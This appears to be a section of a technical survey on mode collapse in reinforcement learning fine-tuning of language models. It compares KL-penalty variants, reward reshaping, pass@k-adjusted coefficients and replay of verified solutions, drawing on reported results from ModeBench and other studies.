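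Under the same formula, the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every option that the reference model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty therefore prevents mode collapse. But at β = 0.01 the neglected plot has a probability of about two in a billion, so in practice no reader would see it.

A stronger penalty can reduce diversity at the optimum if the reference model has little diversity. Suppose the reference model sets 90 percent of its stories at sea and 10 percent in a forest, and the forest stories get 0.2 more reward. At a β of about 0.09, the extra reward offsets the reference model's bias toward the sea, and the optimum is an even split. Raising β further moves the optimum back toward 90 to 10, and the effective number of settings falls from 2 toward about 1.4.

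### When correct answers earn the same reward

In RLVR, all correct solutions usually get the same reward, so the relative odds of any two correct solutions stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a reference model solves a problem with algebra in 45 percent of its attempts, solves it with geometry in 5 percent, and fails in the rest. With β at 0.3, the odds of a correct solution rise by a factor of exp(1/0.3), or 28. Algebra rises to 87 percent of attempts and geometry to nearly 10 percent, so algebra is still nine times as common as geometry.

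GX-Chen and colleagues list the reference model's own preferences as a second cause of collapse. If the reference model strongly prefers one kind of good answer, the trained model inherits that preference, and lowering β doesn't weaken it. This explains why RLVR fails to correct an imbalance, but not why an imbalance would grow.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards to preserve diversity. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum if r + β ln ρ is the same for both. MARA uses a good response with high probability under the reference model as an anchor, and raises the rewards of less likely good responses until their sums match the anchor's. If each method had only one wording, geometry would need a bonus of β ln 9, or about 0.11 when β is 0.05. The researchers report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models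 and in a model that designs molecules.

MARA's target evens out the probabilities of individual responses, but two long responses can have very different probabilities just because of their wording. An oddly worded algebra solution would therefore also get a bonus, and a solution method that can be worded in more ways would get a larger share of the total probability.

### Collapse among correct solutions

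Counting the different methods used to solve ordinary mathematics problems is difficult. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program can count them. It has five kinds of problem: coloring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing a Python function that returns divisors, solving an equation with steps from a menu (MathIR), and choosing ingredients for a snack (PantryPlan). For each correct answer, the program identifies the solution mode, such as the set of ingredients or the series of equations, ignoring superficial differences. These modes are meaning classes in the sense used here, and the program identifies them without embeddings or a language model as judge.

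The researchers measure diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem have different modes. This measure is 0 if all correct answers share one mode and 0.5 if two modes are equally common. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms on each kind of problem, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem type. The original model produced more than one mode for 73 of the 128 Python test problems. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

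They also tested seven commercial and open models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-coloring problems. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but they gave an average of only 1.16 different colorings per problem. Without the base versions of these models, we can't tell how much of the narrowing came from RLVR.

When correct modes earn equal rewards, the optimum of the penalized objective keeps their original proportions, so d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training process. A mode that is slightly more common, perhaps by chance, appears in more of the sampled answers and receives more reinforcement, which makes it more common still. A rare mode gets few chances to recover, since a mode with a probability of 1 percent appears in only about 15 percent of groups of 16 answers.

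Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. They argue that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. They propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare good outcomes get more reward. The KL penalty then instead sets how far the model moves from the reference toward producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

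### Experiments that varied the penalty

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. With the KL coefficient β at 0.05, summaries of the same post were much less diverse after RLHF than after SFT when measured by n-grams or embedding distance, but an entailment measure showed no meaningful difference. When they repeated RLHF with other values of β, higher values gave less diverse summaries of each post and generally worse ones. They had expected a stronger penalty to increase diversity and somewhat reduce quality.

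Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *SuperHF*, using a LLaMA model of the same size. Their method samples several answers to a question, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and trains the model on it with a supervised loss and a KL penalty. With no penalty, the model reached the highest reward but gave very similar answers. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, its answers were about as similar to one another as the base model's, and the reward was only slightly lower. They also tried coefficients from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, and found that a wider range of coefficients combined high reward with varied answers when training started from an instruction-tuned model.

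d'Aliberti and colleagues added a KL penalty to Dr. GRPO and tried six coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The table compares the strongest penalty with their own method, which replays earlier correct answers and which a later part of this section describes.

| Problem | Training | Chance that two correct answers differ in mode | Problems solved within eight attempts |
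|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the penalty kept diversity very high and the model still solved most problems. On MathIR, it preserved little diversity, and the model solved about a quarter as many problems as it did with replay. A stronger penalty kept more diversity but led the model to solve fewer problems, on average, across the three kinds of problem where the original model's diversity was measurable.

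### Why the results differ

#### What the reference model could already do

Before training, the small Qwen model's diversity on PantryPlan was 0.91, so a penalty that keeps the model close to such a reference preserves a lot of variety. The penalty also reduces accuracy only slightly if the reference model often succeeds. With β at 0.3, the optimal policy raises a 10 percent success rate to 76 percent, but a 0.1 percent rate to less than 3 percent. The small model may have started out much weaker on MathIR than on PantryPlan. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 88 percent of PantryPlan problems within eight attempts but only 23 percent of MathIR problems.

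PantryPlan answers also can hardly differ in wording. Each answer is six binary digits, one for each available ingredient, so nearly all of the KL divergence comes from the choice of ingredients. In a 500-token story, a model could avoid much of the same penalty by returning to the reference model's style while still repeating one plot.

#### What the studies measured

Mukobi and colleagues measured similarity with METEOR, a machine-translation score that compares words. They paired answers from the same collection of prompts, so the two answers in a pair generally responded to different questions. This method detects a model that gives the same reply, such as an apology, to different questions, but not one that always answers a particular question the same way. Kirk and colleagues found the largest losses of diversity among responses to a single prompt. A stronger KL penalty could reduce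 stock replies across prompts without restoring variety within each prompt.

The penalties also differed, since Kirk and colleagues used reverse KL and Mukobi and colleagues used forward KL, which penalizes lost options more heavily.

#### Whether training reached the optimum

Neither of these differences explains why diversity fell in the summarization experiment. The reference model was the SFT model, which was more diverse than the RLHF model. As β grows, the optimum approaches the SFT model, so diversity should eventually rise toward the SFT level. The drop suggests that training had not reached the optimum.

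PPO, which Kirk and colleagues used, is sensitive to its settings. In the hyperparameter searches by Mukobi and colleagues, 37 percent of PPO runs became unstable and only 15 percent increased the reward. A learning rate that works at one β may work badly at another.

Sampling noise during training is another possible cause. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained repeatedly on its own samples, with the same reward for every response. They proved that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, sampling noise lowers the expected entropy even though the average update is zero. In their experiments, entropy fell even when every response received a reward of −1, which should make common responses less likely. A KL penalty estimated from samples adds noise in proportion to β, so a strong penalty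 might narrow a model in this way. Repeating the summarization experiment with exact per-token KL values would test this.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has the problem described earlier, because its loss includes a KL estimate with the wrong gradient. The paper avoids interpreting β as a force pulling the model toward the reference. Kirk and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, so this problem can't explain their result.

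All three experiments compare diversity with the KL penalty coefficient, not with the resulting KL divergence. None of them separates that divergence into differences in meaning and differences in wording for the same saved models. ModeBench would make this separation fairly easy, since its program already sorts answers into modes and d'Aliberti and colleagues have released their trained models.

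### Changing what the penalty covers

#### Forward KL and other divergences

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

D_f(π ‖ ρ) = Σ ρ(y) · f(π(y) / ρ(y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Both directions of KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence belong to this family. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that research on RLVR has concentrated on reverse KL and overlooked the others as a way to prevent collapse.

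With a forward KL penalty, the optimum has a different form. Huang and colleagues derive it for a single training update, and with the reference model in place of the current model it reads

π*(y) = β ρ(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with two plots, a reward gap of 0.2 and β at 0.05, the odds are about 8 to 1 instead of 55 to 1. With β at 0.001, the model still writes the less favored plot about once in 400 stories, whereas under reverse KL it would practically never do so. (The same β isn't necessarily an equally strong penalty in both cases.)

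Forward KL therefore reduces the effect of a reward gap, but a rate of once in 400 is still close to collapse. It also doesn't change the balance among correct answers with equal rewards, which keep their old proportions under either penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues find that forward KL can lead to a target concentrated on one kind of answer, and that its reputation for covering every option doesn't hold in reinforcement learning.

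Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier work in which forward KL increased diversity but made the output worse. They keep the usual KL penalty and add a reward for novelty. A small network predicts the representation of the text once the next token is added, and the language model gets a bonus when that prediction is poor and the token it chose wasn't its most likely one. On Reddit summaries with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, ordinary RLHF lowered the share of distinct n-grams from 0.40 to 0.21, and the novelty reward brought it back to 0.28. Ordinary RLHF raised average embedding similarity from 0.54 to 0.70, and the novelty reward reduced it to 0.67. The novelty reward therefore recovered 37 percent of the loss in variety of wording, but only 18 percent of the loss measured by embeddings.

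#### Penalizing changes among correct answers only

An ordinary KL penalty also discourages the model from becoming more accurate. Suppose the trained model is right with probability a and the reference model with probability b. With correct and incorrect answers as the two classes, the earlier split into meaning and wording becomes

KL(π ‖ ρ) = KL(a ‖ b) + a · KL(π⁺ ‖ ρ⁺) + (1 − a) · KL(π⁻ ‖ ρ⁻).

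Here π⁺ and ρ⁺ are the two models' distributions over correct answers, and π⁻ and ρ⁻ are their distributions over incorrect answers. Huang and colleagues propose penalizing only KL(π⁺ ‖ ρ⁺), which they call conditional KL.

The conditional penalty for a correct answer is estimated as β times the difference between its log-ratio, ln(π/ρ), and the average log-ratio of the correct answers in its group. This penalty is subtracted from the answer's reward. If two correct solutions have log-ratios of 3 and 1, the average is 2, so the first loses β from its reward and the second gains β. An ordinary penalty would subtract 3β and β. If both solutions had become more likely by the same factor, the conditional penalty would be zero for each. Incorrect answers receive no conditional penalty.

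When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on the MATH problems with GRPO, conditional KL with a coefficient of 1 preserved the distribution over correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a coefficient of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the data. Without a penalty, the model did better on problems similar to the training set, but its success over many attempts collapsed on a much harder test, Apex 2025. Models trained with conditional KL generalized better than those trained with ordinary KL.

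The approach penalizes changes to a correct solution's wording as well as changes to the solution method. The researchers measure diversity as the entropy of whole correct responses, which also combines the two kinds of variation. Because the proportions of correct solutions come from the reference model, a solution method that was rare before training stays rare. The approach also needs a clear division between right and wrong answers, which stories don't have.

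#### A stronger penalty on easy problems

Developers can also vary the strength of the penalty between prompts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study training that maximizes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that with right-or-wrong rewards its optimum is the same as that of ordinary RLVR with a separate coefficient for each problem,

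β_eff = β / [k(1 − p)^(k−1)],

where p is the success rate at the optimum. The coefficient is high for problems that the model already solves often, where a further gain in single-attempt accuracy adds little to the chance of success in k attempts.

For example, with k = 4 and β = 0.5, ordinary RLVR would raise a success rate of 50 percent to 88 percent, while pass@4 training would raise it only to 61 percent. On a harder problem that starts at 5 percent, ordinary RLVR would reach 28 percent and pass@4 training 34 percent. In experiments on mathematics and programming, training with the adjusted coefficients or equivalent changes to the reward performed as well as a method that optimizes pass@k directly, and it required generating far fewer responses.

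This reduces the pressure to repeat whatever already works. But two correct methods for the same problem still earn equal rewards, so the optimum leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A model that solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by geometry would still do so for any k.

#### Replaying verified solutions

The replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues works on the modes directly:

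1. When the model first finds a correct answer with a new mode, the program stores one example, up to 16 for each problem.
2. At every update, the program selects one problem with stored examples and trains the model to reproduce them, giving each mode equal weight.
3. Ordinary RLVR continues alongside on newly sampled answers.

Replay keeps training the model on modes it has almost stopped producing. A KL penalty can preserve only modes that were common in the reference model, whereas replay can also strengthen modes that were rare there, as long as the model generates them at least once.

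Adding replay to Dr. GRPO improved both diversity and correctness at three model sizes. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points.

| Model | Problems solved within eight attempts | Chance that two correct answers differ in mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 | +29.4 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 | +27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 | +13.4 |

When the researchers replayed modes in proportion to how often the model produced them, instead of equally, the smallest model found about 0.3 fewer additional modes per problem in eight attempts, with no detectable difference in correctness. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and another RLVR algorithm, replay made almost no difference on PantryPlan. On MathIR, the same model ended up solving 74 percent of problems with replay and none without it, though this comparison used only one training run for each.

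Replay requires a program that can tell different solutions apart. On standard mathematics tests, the program checks only the final answer, so an algebraic and a geometric solution count as the same mode and only one of them is stored. Replay still recovered some lost coverage on these tests. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the original model solved 87.5 percent of the problems within 32 attempts, the model trained with Dr. GRPO solved 76.7 percent, and the model with replay solved 85.0 percent. For stories, a language model would have to sort the plots, and any plots it failed to distinguish would share a single stored example.
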